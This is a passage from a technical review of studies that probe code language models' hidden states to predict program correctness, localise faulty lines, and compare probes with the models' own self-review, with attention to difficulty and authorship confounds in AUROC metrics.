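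AutoProbe's gain over the last-token probe is clearly large only for the security label, at 8 points on average and 13 for Code Llama 13B. Combining hidden states may not be the cause, though. Vu and colleagues also probed single hidden states, taken from each of the four tokens at different layers, and used the test results to pick the best one for each model. These averaged 88.5 percent, slightly more than AutoProbe. That figure is an upper bound because the selection used test results, but it suggests that OpenIA's main problem on this label was reading the wrong hidden state. The text-based CodeT5+ classifier also did slightly better than OpenIA on security, perhaps because the labels come from tools that inspect the code without running it.

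### Where in the response the signal lies

Bui and colleagues found that the best of each model's 32 layers for standalone tasks was the 16th for Code Llama 7B, the 20th for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and the 28th for Magicoder. The choice of token mattered less in the last layer than in the first. In the last layer, the final token of the code gave the best results, and for Code Llama 7B the F1 score ranged from 0.66 to 0.75 depending on the token.

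Klassert examined token positions in four newer models, always using the last layer. Each model wrote ten responses to 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems and 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks. Klassert discarded responses without a program, divided the rest by problem, and trained three kinds of probe. Single-token probes read one hidden state. Multi-token probes read two, joined end to end. The third kind is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the hidden states one after another, from the start of the code to the end of the response, and keeps a running summary. These are the AUROC scores on LiveCodeBench:

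| Model | First token of response | Last token of code | First and last tokens of code | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.863 | 0.903 | 0.901 | 0.890 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.780 | 0.861 | 0.867 | 0.851 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.798 | 0.891 | 0.886 | 0.785 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.817 | 0.854 | 0.859 | 0.814 |

More elaborate probes bring no worthwhile gain. Adding a second token changes AUROC by less than 0.01, and the LSTM does worse than a single token with every model. On BigCodeBench, where single-token scores are only about 0.64 to 0.73, an LSTM restricted to the ends of lines beat the best single token for three models, but by less than 0.03. Klassert also tried feeding the LSTM only the tokens where Qwen3-Coder was uncertain, on the theory that mistakes happen there, but the tokens where it was confident worked better.

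This seems to conflict with AutoProbe's gains. The difference may be because AutoProbe also chooses among layers, while Klassert used only the last one. If so, reading a better layer would help more than reading additional tokens. However, the two studies used different models and tasks, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Klassert's highest F1 score, 0.96 for Nemotron on LiveCodeBench, is only slightly above the 0.93 that answering "correct" every time would score, because 87.5 percent of the Nemotron programs in that dataset are correct. It is therefore not a clear improvement on the 0.83 that Bui and colleagues reached. The F1 of 0.85 for Qwen3-Coder is more impressive, because only 58 percent of its programs pass and always answering "correct" would score 0.74. AUROC does not depend on the balance of labels, and by that measure the probes for both models work well.

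The scores for the first token are high considering that the model has not yet written any code, so part of every score in the table may reflect how hard the problem is. AUROC rises by 0.04 to 0.09 from the first token to the end of the code. Tokens before the final one also carry some of the added information. When Klassert trained and tested probes on positions picked at random from the start of the code onwards, AUROC was 0.82 for Qwen3-Coder and between 0.72 and 0.77 for the other three models.

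A probe's probabilities can also be useful in themselves if programs it rates at 0.7 pass about 70 percent of the time. Klassert measured this with the Brier skill score, 1 − B/B₀, where B is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and B₀ is the same quantity for a predictor that always gives the overall pass rate. On an existing set of Qwen3-Coder responses, a last-token probe scored 0.59, and the best of six methods for correcting the model's output confidence scored 0.47. Some responses in that set contain no code. These always fail and are probably easy to recognise, so the probe may score lower on actual programs.

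Diffusion language models start with a block of masked tokens and fill them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right, so probes can track the signal from step to step. In *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, Chiu and Liu (2026) studied two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on 257 MBPP problems and three kinds of non-coding task. They ran each model for 128 steps, recorded hidden states at seven of them, and trained a separate logistic regression for each combination of step, layer and region of the output.

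On MBPP, AUROC was about 0.75 at the first step, when the whole answer was still masked, and later peaked at 0.84 to 0.87. Chiu and Liu attribute the initial signal to the prompt's difficulty, because a probe on the last prompt token of Qwen-2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, did about as well. Output length does not explain the result, since AUROC on MBPP did not fall when they compared outputs of similar length. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.53 to 0.58 across all the tasks.

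Chiu and Liu describe this build-up as unique to diffusion models. But they probed the left-to-right model only at the end of the prompt, so they could not have detected a rise during writing. Klassert's figures show a rise of similar size in ordinary models between the start of the response and the end of the code. More likely, any model's hidden states become more informative as the program takes shape. Chiu and Liu used one program per problem, so their study doesn't show whether the later signal would separate good and bad attempts at the same task.

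### Finding the faulty lines

A developer who is warned that a program is probably wrong still has to find the mistake. In *Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe PtTrust, a system that ranks the lines of a faulty program by risk. They developed it with Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company that runs private language models for businesses. They designed it for the data such a company has, which includes plenty of its own code, with past bugs and their fixes, but few examples of model output in which someone has marked the faulty lines.

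PtTrust therefore learns in two stages. In the first, a language model reads existing code, and the system records the hidden state at the end of each line from a layer in the first quarter of the network. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that compresses each hidden state s into a short code z with few non-zero entries and reconstructs s from it:

z = TopK( W₁(s − b₁) + b₂ ),  ŝ = W₂z + b₁

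TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖s − ŝ‖², plus a penalty when the sparse codes for a correct line and a faulty one are too close. When no real bugs are available, the researchers create faulty code by deleting or swapping lines. In the second stage, a small network learns from a few labelled programs to rank lines using their sparse codes.

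Huang and colleagues could not publish Fujitsu's internal data and results because of company rules, so the evidence comes from public benchmarks. The labelled examples came from 368 Python problems, and GPT-4o marked most of the faulty lines. They tested PtTrust on code editing, translation between Python and Java, and repair of Java programs, using models of 15 to 34 billion parameters. They measured the share of all faulty tokens that were in the top-ranked lines.

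On translations by Code Llama 34B, PtTrust's top-ranked line contained 22 percent of the faulty tokens, compared with 14 percent for a probe trained directly on the hidden states and 4 percent for a ranking by output confidence. With the other two models, PtTrust led the direct probe by more, 22 percent to 5 and 18 percent to 5. These large relative gains support the idea of learning from unlabelled code first when labels are scarce. But on Java repair with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, output confidence did better than PtTrust, 25 percent to 19.

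PtTrust was much less useful for judging whole programs. Its accuracy on the editing and translation tasks was between 51 and 63 percent, and in three of the six combinations of model and task, always giving the same answer would have been more accurate. It is therefore better suited to examining a program that has already failed a test than to deciding whether a program needs testing.

Klassert reached a similar conclusion using LiveCodeBench programs written by Qwen3-Coder and GPT-OSS. To obtain labels, Klassert had another model repair each failing program with as few changes as possible, kept the first repair that passed the tests, and marked the changed lines. In a manual check of 100 labelled samples, nearly 90 percent of the labels matched the bug's location.

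When the data included working programs, the line-level probes reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.76, far better than chance. But faulty lines are so rare that most warnings would still be false, and F1 did not exceed 0.32 even with the best cut-off. The imbalance lowers F1 here even though the ranking is informative, which is the opposite of the problem with Nemotron's whole-program score.

Klassert then limited the task to programs known to be faulty and asked how often at least one faulty line appeared among the top-ranked ones. The best probe scored every token and gave each line the score of its most suspicious token:

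| Model | Top line, probe | Top line, random | Top three, probe | Top three, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 62% | 38% | 81% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 49% | 19% | 71% | 38% |

The 81 percent figure is in the thesis's abstract, but the result for GPT-OSS is a bigger improvement on chance. Repairs changed 42 percent of the lines in Qwen3-Coder's programs, which makes a faulty line easy to pick by chance, but only 17 percent of the lines in GPT-OSS's. However, the GPT-OSS test set has only about 80 programs. Random ranking is also a weak baseline. Ranking lines by length alone could beat it, because a longer line has more tokens that might score highly and more that a repair might change.

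Klassert compares the 81 percent with PtTrust's best top-three result, 64 percent on code editing, but the two numbers measure different things. Klassert counts a success if any of the top three lines is faulty, while PtTrust reports the share of all faulty tokens that its top three lines contain, which is harder to raise when a bug spans many lines.

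## Whether the probe detects faulty code or hard problems

Klassert's probes predicted the outcome fairly well from the first token of the response, before the model had written any code. There was no bug to detect yet, so that signal must come from the problem. Probes applied to finished programs may be relying on the same signal.

### Predicting success from the prompt

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) measures how much the prompt alone reveals about whether a model's code will be correct. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved 40.1 percent of 444 LiveCodeBench problems on its first attempt. A linear probe then predicted each outcome from the hidden state at the last prompt token, in one of the top eight of the model's 36 layers. Its AUROC averaged 0.881 over 50 random splits of the problems, with the layer chosen on the training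 problems each time. The eight layers performed almost equally well, so the result depends little on which one was chosen.

Di Cicco gives a margin of ±0.008, but the 50 divisions all reuse the same 444 problems. A standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUROC gives a margin of about ±0.035 for a sample of this size.

The probe might simply be picking up the length of the problem statement. A classifier that received only the number of prompt tokens reached 0.657, and three non-linear versions of it did no better. Di Cicco therefore removed the effect of length from each number in the hidden state:

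h̃ⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼ · n)

Here n is the number of prompt tokens, and aⱼ and bⱼ are the constants that best predict the j-th number from n on the training problems. A probe trained on the remainders still reached 0.842, so length accounts for little of the signal.

Length is only a crude measure of difficulty, though. LiveCodeBench rates its problems as easy, medium or hard, and the 444 problems include all three levels, but Di Cicco does not test how well that rating alone predicts success. The model was also limited to 1,024 tokens per attempt. If a problem needs a longer program, the attempt will be cut off and fail, and a probe may be able to predict this from the prompt.

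Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with four models in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They counted a LiveCodeBench problem as solved if at least one of five attempts passed. Their linear probes reached 0.91 and 0.90 for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, 0.81 for a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and 0.67 to 0.71 for gpt-oss-20b, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do.

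They also trained a classifier on the words of the prompt alone, giving more weight to rarer words. It reached 0.86 and 0.84 for the Qwen2.5-Coder models, 0.05 or 0.06 below the probes, and 0.83 for the DeepSeek-trained one, slightly above the probe. Much of what these probes detect is therefore visible in the topic and wording of the problem. The Qwen2.5-Coder models solved only about one problem in seven, so the probes' lead for them is based on few correct solutions.

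The same difficulty arises outside code. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* describes cues in factual questions that let a classifier predict mistakes without detecting what the model knows. For instance, if a model does better on questions with two possible answers, the classifier can learn to predict success whenever it sees such a question. The last prompt token is still convenient for early warning, and *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) also probes it to predict insecure code.

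A hard problem here means one that is hard for the model being probed, though it may be easy for a person. Lugoloobi and colleagues separated difficulty for the model from difficulty for people using competition maths problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes on the prompt's hidden states could recover both the human ratings (correlation 0.83 to 0.87) and the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). The probe for the model's own success predicted which problems gpt-oss would fail better than the human ratings did. The hidden states therefore contain some information about this model's abilities, but that is still information about the problem.

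### Pooled and within-problem AUROC

A probe can partly separate passing from failing candidates without using any information about their code. Suppose a model writes four candidates for an easy problem, three of which pass, and four for a hard problem, one of which passes. The probe scores every candidate for the easy problem 0.8 and every candidate for the hard problem 0.2.

There are four passing and four failing programs, which makes 16 pairs of one passing and one failing program:

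| Passing program | Failing program | Pairs | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 9 | Passing program scores higher | 9 |
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 3 | Tie | 1.5 |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 3 | Tie | 1.5 |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 1 | Failing program scores higher | 0 |

A tie counts as half a point, so the total is 12 out of 16 and the pooled AUROC is 0.75. Within-problem AUROC uses only the six pairs where both programs attempt the same problem. All six are ties, so this AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

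The two measures are related by a simple formula. Let pᵢ and fᵢ be the numbers of passing and failing candidates for problem i, and P and F the totals over all problems. The share of pairs that come from the same problem is

s = Σ pᵢfᵢ / (P · F)

and

pooled AUROC = s · A_within + (1 − s) · A_across

where A_within is the within-problem AUROC and A_across is the same measure for pairs from different problems. In the example, s is 6/16, A_within is 0.5 and A_across is 9/10, which again gives 0.75.

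The share s shrinks quickly as the number of problems grows. With 200 problems, each with five passing and five failing candidates, it is 0.5 percent. On a benchmark of ordinary size, almost all the comparisons in pooled AUROC are therefore between programs for different problems. A perfect bug detector would rank those pairs correctly, but so would many scores that don't depend on the program.

The highest pooled AUROC such a score can reach depends on how consistently the model solves or fails each problem. Suppose every candidate's score is its problem's true pass rate. The pooled AUROC is then 0.83 if pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 1.0 if the model solves each problem either always or never. A probe could therefore reach 0.88 or 0.89 by estimating how hard each problem is, without detecting any bugs.

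Within-problem AUROC can be computed only on problems for which the model wrote both passing and failing programs. This leaves fewer problems, so the results are noisier, and they don't show how well the probe works on problems that are very easy or very hard for the model.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested a probe on logic puzzles, both across different puzzles and between answers to the same puzzle. The probe used a 2.6-billion-parameter model's hidden states from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, and predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. On another 1,164 puzzles, a baseline that combined token probabilities with simple features of the question did about as well as the hidden states, so difficulty could explain much of the probe's score across puzzles. But when Kirin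 compared a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74 percent of the time.

That test had only 73 pairs, so the figure could easily be 10 points too high or too low. Kirin also found that on the second set of puzzles the effect was strongest where the model would state the wrong answer sooner than the right one, so the probe may have detected how close the model was to answering. Comparing answers to the same problem removes the influence of difficulty, but the two answers can still differ in ways other than correctness.

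### Adding the program to the prompt

Campos and colleagues made the comparison for code. They used 454 LiveCodeBench problems, each in Python, C++ and Java, and sampled ten programs per problem in each language from Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. They split the data by problem, using 60 percent for training and the rest for choosing a layer and testing, and repeated the experiment with three different splits.

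Each model also judged its own programs. In this judging pass, the model received the problem and one candidate and had to say whether the candidate was correct, with a single Yes or No. gpt-oss normally reasons before answering, so the group filled in the beginning of its reply to make it answer directly. They then trained the same kind of linear probe on three hidden states: the one from which the model produces its verdict, the one at the last token of the code as the model originally wrote it, and the one at the last token of the original prompt. All three probes predicted whether the program passed its tests. These are the average AUROC scores over the three languages, when the training and test programs were in the same language:

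| Model | Read-out position | Pooled | Within-problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Last prompt token | 0.891 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Last code token | 0.895 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Judging pass | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Last prompt token | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Last code token | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Judging pass | 0.851 | 0.772 |

All candidates for a problem in one language have the same prompt, so the within-problem score at the last prompt token should be exactly 0.5. The small excess is probably due to rounding differences between runs. Campos and colleagues report that rerunning the same setup on another machine can change an AUROC by up to 0.02, and they do not interpret smaller differences.

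For Qwen3-Coder, the within-problem score shows that access to the finished program helps the probe a little. Given one passing and one failing program for the same problem, the probe at the last code token picks the passing one 62 percent of the time. In the pooled comparison, a probe with access to the finished program does no better than one with access only to the problem.

For gpt-oss, the prompt is much less informative, which agrees with the 0.67 to 0.71 that Lugoloobi and colleagues found for the same model. Reading the program raises the pooled score by 0.14, and the within-problem score reaches 0.781. This is the best evidence so far that a probe can detect something about the program itself. Problem difficulty cannot explain the within-problem score, and neither can a difference in style between human and model authors, because gpt-oss wrote both the passing and the failing programs.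 The result also does not depend on the reasoning that gpt-oss wrote before the code, since the judging pass omits that reasoning and scores nearly as high.

It is still unclear what the probe detects in these programs. gpt-oss failed to return any code more often than Qwen3-Coder did, so some of its failing programs may be visibly unfinished, which would make them easy to recognise. A general sign of faulty logic should also carry over to other programming languages, but the within-problem score falls to 0.62 when the probe is tested on a language it was not trained on.

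A signal of problem difficulty can help a developer decide which problems need careful testing, and with Qwen3-Coder nearly all of that signal is available before the model generates any code. It doesn't help a developer choose among ten candidate programs for the same problem. Campos and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a within-problem measure alongside the pooled one. They point out that accuracy and F1 have the same weakness as pooled AUROC when calculated across programs for different problems, as they are in the results for OpenIA.

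### Programs that differ by a single fault

Two programs for the same problem can still differ in length, style and algorithm. Ribeiro and colleagues tried to remove those differences too, by fitting directions on pairs of programs that were identical except for one fault. They used the same four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as in their comparison of probe designs, and built the pairs as follows:

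1. They took a benchmark's reference solution and made one small automatic edit, such as changing a plus to a minus, replacing a constant or deleting a statement. Software testers call the result a mutant. The program that made the edits had 20 types to choose from and checked the types of the variables, to avoid faults that would only cause an immediate crash.
2. They ran the tests and kept only the mutants that failed. This left 27,928 mutants for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.
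3. They fitted a mean-difference direction on pairs of a solution and its mutant, and chose a layer using pairs from other tasks.
4. They tested the direction on pairs from the remaining tasks, and then on the four-way task from their earlier experiments, in which the wrong candidates are real failed attempts.

The table compares the results with those of the ordinary method, which uses real failed attempts to fit the probe. The figures are percentages, averaged over the four models, the prompts and the read-out positions.

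| Benchmark | Single-fault fit, new solution–mutant pairs | Single-fault fit, four-way task | Ordinary fit, four-way task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 83.3 | 19.6 | 56.7 |
| HumanEval | 71.6 | 47.6 | 52.8 |

On BigCodeBench, the direction separates a correct solution from a damaged copy well but is almost useless for separating it from real failed attempts. All four models scored below 25 percent on the four-way task. Using PCA instead of the mean difference, or fitting on every mutant instead of one per task, changed the result by less than a percentage point.

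Part of the loss comes from choosing the wrong layer, because the layer that best separates solutions from mutants is not the one that best ranks real candidates. Choosing the layer on real candidates raised accuracy from 19.6 to 32.9 percent. But even the best layer on the test set reached only 36.8 percent, against 61.6 percent for the ordinary method, so most of the gap comes from the direction itself.

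The ordinary direction may depend heavily on the difference in style between benchmark authors and language models. This would also explain why such directions did not help Ribeiro and Devanbu rank BigCodeBench programs that all came from the same model.

Another part of the experiment is some evidence against this. Ribeiro and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, rewrite some of the mutants with different names and structure, and kept the rewrites that failed in the same way as the original. With these added to the fitting data, some pairs contrasted a benchmark solution with faulty code in a model's wording. If a difference in style were enough, accuracy on the four-way task should have risen, but it stayed at 19.0 percent. The test is inconclusive because a rewrite starts from the reference solution and may keep its algorithm and most of its structure.

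Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a mutated copy is a different task from judging independent attempts. A mutated copy keeps the solution's plan and has one local defect, whereas a failed attempt may have followed a different plan from the start. If a direction is fitted only on local defects, its training data includes no examples of that second kind of failure.

This doesn't explain why the accuracy on BigCodeBench was below 25 percent. A possible reason is that an arbitrary edit usually makes code less natural, so a direction fitted on solutions and mutants may partly measure how probable the code is under the model. Such a direction would be misleading on BigCodeBench, where the reference solution rarely has the highest average token probability of the four candidates. Checking whether the single-fault scores correlate with token probability would test this explanation.

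On HumanEval, the single-fault direction loses only about 5 points, even though it was fitted without any real failed attempts. This suggests that it detects something inserted faults and real mistakes have in common. But accuracy varied widely between models, from 38 percent for CodeLlama to 61 percent for Qwen.

The true baseline may also be well above 25 percent if the three failed attempts resemble one another. Directions fitted on an unrelated set of simple, model-written tasks reached 42.6 percent on HumanEval, only 5 points below the single-fault direction. Without a comparison with shuffled labels, the HumanEval result is weak evidence that the direction detects faults.

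### Inserted faults and real mistakes

The experiment also assumes that mutants are a reasonable substitute for the mistakes models make. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their editing program checks only types and may introduce faults that no model or developer would produce.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, debugged by hand 557 incorrect HumanEval programs from six models released in 2022 and 2023, including GPT-4. Most of the errors affected several lines, and the most common causes were a wrong overall approach and an incorrect condition. They report that 84 percent of the faulty code needed more than 50 character edits to become correct, and 53 percent needed more than 200. A typical mutant, by contrast, differs from the solution by a few characters.

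The edit counts exaggerate the difference, because Wang and colleagues usually compared a faulty program with the benchmark's own solution, which may be written quite differently. In one of their examples, a HumanEval task that involves adding up the odd numbers at even positions, GPT-3.5 made the familiar mistake of starting its loop at position 1. Changing that 1 to a 0 would correct the program, and replacing a constant is one of the edits that Ribeiro and colleagues use. But the reference solution is a single line without an ordinary loop, so turning one program into the other takes many edits. A mutant of that line could add up the numbers at the same wrong positions and still look nothing like GPT-3.5's program.

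Hardware design provides more direct evidence that mutants and real mistakes differ. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 language models to review modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each of 42 designs had both a faulty module written by a language model and a mutant of the correct module. In total, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real faults (5.6 percent) but only 9 of 504 mutants (1.8 percent). Mahmud suggests that a mutant stands out because it changes one visible token, whereas a model's own bug is part of code that the model generated to look right. These results concern the models' answers, not their hidden states, but they make it plausible that a direction fitted on mutants would miss subtler mistakes.

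Ribeiro and colleagues suggest having a language model insert more realistic faults, although they avoided this themselves because it makes the labels less reliable. Klassert's repaired programs might be better still, because each differs from the model's own failed program by a real mistake and little else. If a direction fitted on such pairs ranked real candidates well, unrealistic mutants would probably explain the poor result on BigCodeBench. If it ranked them poorly too, the ordinary direction's success on that benchmark would more likely depend on something other than the faults.

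## Probes compared with the model's own review of its code

Asking a model whether its program works is simpler than probing its activations. It requires no labelled programs or access to hidden states, so it also works with models that companies offer only online. A probe is worth building only if it detects failures that the model's own review misses, or detects the same failures with less computation.

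### Ways to ask a model

Researchers use several kinds of self-review, which require very different amounts of compute. The table lists the main ones. It also includes the likelihood the model assigns to its code, which researchers often use as a baseline even though it doesn't involve asking the model a question.

| Method | What the model does | Score | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the code | Writes or reads the program | Average log-probability of the program's tokens | Nothing extra if the model has just written the program |
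| Rating in words | Rates the program on a scale such as "Very low" to "Very high" | The level, converted to a number and weighted by its probability | One reading of the task and program, plus a few tokens |
| Probability of "True" or "Yes" | Reads the program and a question about it | Probability of that word as the next token | One reading |
| Written verdict | Answers Yes or No | The more probable of the two | One reading |
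| Verdict after reasoning | Works through the program, then answers | A verdict or a rating | One reading, plus often more than a thousand generated tokens |

Once a model has read a program, applying a linear probe takes almost no extra compute, so probing takes about as much compute as asking the model for a one-word verdict. It takes much less than letting the model reason first. Campos and colleagues measured a median of 1,101 generated tokens per candidate when gpt-oss-20b reasoned at medium effort before judging. Preparing a probe takes more resources than running it, because researchers must collect and test the programs it learns from.

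Reviews can be even more elaborate. A prompt in *V₁* (2026) has the model trace the program through test cases without running it, explain its reasoning and give a rating from 1 to 10. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes taking a majority vote over several verdicts, which multiplies the computation, and replacing Yes and No with five labels that range from correct to buggy.

### Picking the correct program out of four

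Ribeiro and Devanbu compared a probe with three of these methods in a paper first titled *Do LLMs Trust the Code They Write?*, which they presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2026. They used the four-way task of telling the reference solution from three failed attempts, and their probe was a LAT direction fitted on other tasks from the same benchmark. The table shows how often each method picked the correct program, in percent:

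| Benchmark and model | Likelihood | Rating in words | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, Mistral | 5.7 | 28.9 | 23.7 | 51.1 |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen | 5.0 | 38.0 | 41.1 | 54.4 |
| BigCodeBench, CodeLlama | 4.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 | 50.3 |
| BigCodeBench, OpenCoder | 6.4 | 24.5 | 27.3 | 56.3 |
| HumanEval, Mistral | 21.3 | 40.6 | 15.3 | 49.3 |
| HumanEval, Qwen | 36.8 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 60.7 |
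| HumanEval, CodeLlama | 21.3 | 28.9 | 26.5 | 41.4 |
| HumanEval, OpenCoder | 36.5 | 31.0 | 9.9 | 44.0 |

The paper reports gains over the best baseline of 13 to 29 percentage points on BigCodeBench and 9 to 26 on HumanEval. For CodeLlama on both benchmarks and OpenCoder on BigCodeBench, the best baseline was a random pick, so self-review did no better than chance. The 26-point gain on HumanEval is Qwen's, using a direction fitted on a small set of model-written tasks, and it depends on choosing that fitting data after seeing the results. With directions fitted on HumanEval itself, as in the table, the gains are 7.5 to 24 points.

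These gains are large, but part of them may come from the difference in authorship between the reference solution and the model-written attempts. The likelihood scores suggest that this difference is a strong cue. On BigCodeBench they are far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, evidently because the models assign higher likelihood to other models' code than to the reference solution.

A probe can use such a cue because its labelled pairs show which end of the direction corresponds to the reference solutions, whereas a prompt doesn't give the model this information. If the model tends to rate familiar-looking code higher, its review will favour the failed attempts. That might explain Qwen's 7 percent on HumanEval, which is too far below chance to be the result of guessing.

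Research on authorship supports the idea that training makes the difference. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested whether commercial models could recognise their own Python programs. When models were shown one program and asked whether they had written it, their balanced accuracy was between 49 and 58 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on a model's own programs and on other models' programs, so guessing gives 50 percent. When shown two programs, most models tended to claim the longer one, and a model's success at picking its own program had a correlation of 0.93 with how often that program was longer.

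A simple classifier trained on short sequences of characters did much better. It could still tell most pairs of authors apart after Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments and type annotations and renamed local variables. Authorship therefore leaves traces that a trained classifier can use, even when a model asked about them cannot. A probe is also a trained classifier, so it might use them too. The study compares models with one another rather than with human benchmark authors, so it shows only that the confound is plausible.

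Applying the same clean-up to the four-way task would be a useful test. If the probe's accuracy fell once all four candidates had uniform names and formatting, style must have contributed to its original accuracy. If accuracy didn't fall, authorship could still explain it, since the classifier also worked after the clean-up.

### Ranking a model's own attempts

Authorship cannot help rank programs that all come from one model, as in Ribeiro and Devanbu's test, which ranked ten of each model's own programs per task. The table shows the percentage of 121 HumanEval tasks on which the top-ranked program passed, and each task counts for 0.8 percentage points. The "single attempt" column gives the pass rate without ranking, when the model writes one program at a low temperature, which makes it mostly pick its most probable tokens.

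| Model | Single attempt | Random pick | Likelihood | Rating in words | Probability of "True" | Probe, fitted on HumanEval | Probe, fitted on model-written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 34.7 | 38.0 | 33.9 | 26.4 | 33.9 | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen | 85.1 | 64.5 | 80.2 | 24.8 | 26.4 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| CodeLlama | 41.3 | 35.5 | 39.7 | 31.4 | 30.6 | 35.5 | 31.4 |
| OpenCoder | 78.5 | 76.9 | 76.0 | 64.5 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 80.2 |

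Both forms of prompted review did worse than a random pick for every model. The probe fitted on HumanEval beat both forms for three models. For OpenCoder, it tied with the probability of "True" and came just behind the rating in words. The probe did better than likelihood for Mistral and Qwen but worse for CodeLlama and OpenCoder. Without the difference in authorship, the probe still usually does better than prompting these small models to review their code, but it is no longer clearly better than likelihood.

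On BigCodeBench, the direction fitted on model-written tasks had little or no advantage over a random pick. It gained 2.2 points for Mistral, 1.1 for CodeLlama and 0.8 for OpenCoder, and lost 0.5 for Qwen. The largest gain was eight tasks out of 367. The test is also hard for any ranking method, because it uses only tasks that three much larger models had failed, and most of those tasks probably had no passing candidate.

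The paper nevertheless reports that ranking improves on pass@1 by an average of 51 percent on BigCodeBench and 21 percent on HumanEval. The BigCodeBench figure must allow several picks per task, because random selection gains 32.5 percent in the same comparison, yet a single random pick does worse than a single attempt. For Qwen, the random pick passes on 5.7 percent of tasks and the single attempt on 7.4 percent. For OpenCoder, the figures are 7.6 and 11.4 percent. The paper's ranking curves count a task as solved if any of the top k programs passes, for k up to five, and most of the improvement appears as k grows.

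With the same number of picks, the best probe solved roughly 14 percent more BigCodeBench tasks than random selection did (1.51 divided by 1.325). That could help a developer willing to test several programs. But for three of the four models on HumanEval, a tool that has to return one program would do as well or better with a single attempt than by using the probe fitted on that benchmark to choose from ten candidates. Ribeiro and Devanbu sampled those candidates at a high temperature to make them varied, which also makes the average candidate worse and probably explains the result.

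The probe was also compared with RankEF, a separate model that learns to rank programs from the results of running them. RankEF's top choice passed less often than the best probe's for Mistral, Qwen and OpenCoder on HumanEval, but only a few of the comparisons in the ranking experiment were statistically significant. The difference in set-up time is clearer, since RankEF took 172 hours of processor time and fitting a probe took seconds.

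### Predicting when a verdict is right

The models in those experiments have 7 to 8 billion parameters and may be too weak to review code well. Campos and colleagues asked each of two larger models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, for a one-word verdict on every program it had written. The verdicts' balanced accuracy ranged from 57 to 74 percent across the datasets.

Qwen3-Coder accepted too many of its own programs, while gpt-oss rejected too many. On BigCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder accepted 72 percent of its programs, although only 40 percent passed the tests. On LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss accepted only 45 percent of its programs, although 80 percent passed. Together with the balanced accuracies, these rates imply that Qwen3-Coder rejected only about 35 percent of its failing programs and that gpt-oss rejected about half of its working ones.

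A developer who cannot rely on every verdict might still want to know which ones to trust. Campos and colleagues call this verdict correctness: whether the Yes or No agrees with the tests. It is a different property from program correctness, since a model that rejects a faulty program has given a correct verdict on an incorrect program. They compared four predictors of it. One is the probability that the model gave to its verdict, and another is a linear probe trained on verdicts already known to be right or wrong. The other two use only a small part of the hidden state, chosen because changing it changes the verdict. The table shows the AUROC of the first two when the training and test problems came from the same benchmark:

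| Model and benchmark | Output confidence | Probe | Yes or No alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 0.672 | 0.699 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 0.555 | 0.639 | 0.61 |
| gpt-oss, LiveCodeBench | 0.569 | 0.829 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss, BigCodeBench | 0.597 | 0.507 | 0.53 |

The last column is calculated from the pass and acceptance rates that the paper gives for one of its three data splits; the paper does not report the column. It shows how well a reader would do by simply trusting whichever answer, Yes or No, is right more often for that model and benchmark.

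Trusting every Yes verdict and distrusting every No accounts for most of the probe's most impressive result. On LiveCodeBench, about 89 percent of gpt-oss's Yes verdicts were right, but only 27 percent of its No verdicts were, so this rule would reach an AUROC of 0.81 without using hidden states. The probe can learn the rule from its labels, because it reads the hidden state from which the model produces its verdict. Output confidence cannot reflect it, because a Yes and a No that each have a probability of 90 percent get the same score.

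The rule explains only part of the probes' lead. On LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java, it would average about 0.62 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.70 for gpt-oss, while the probes reached 0.761 and 0.774. Some of the rest probably comes from detecting problems on which the model's review is unreliable.

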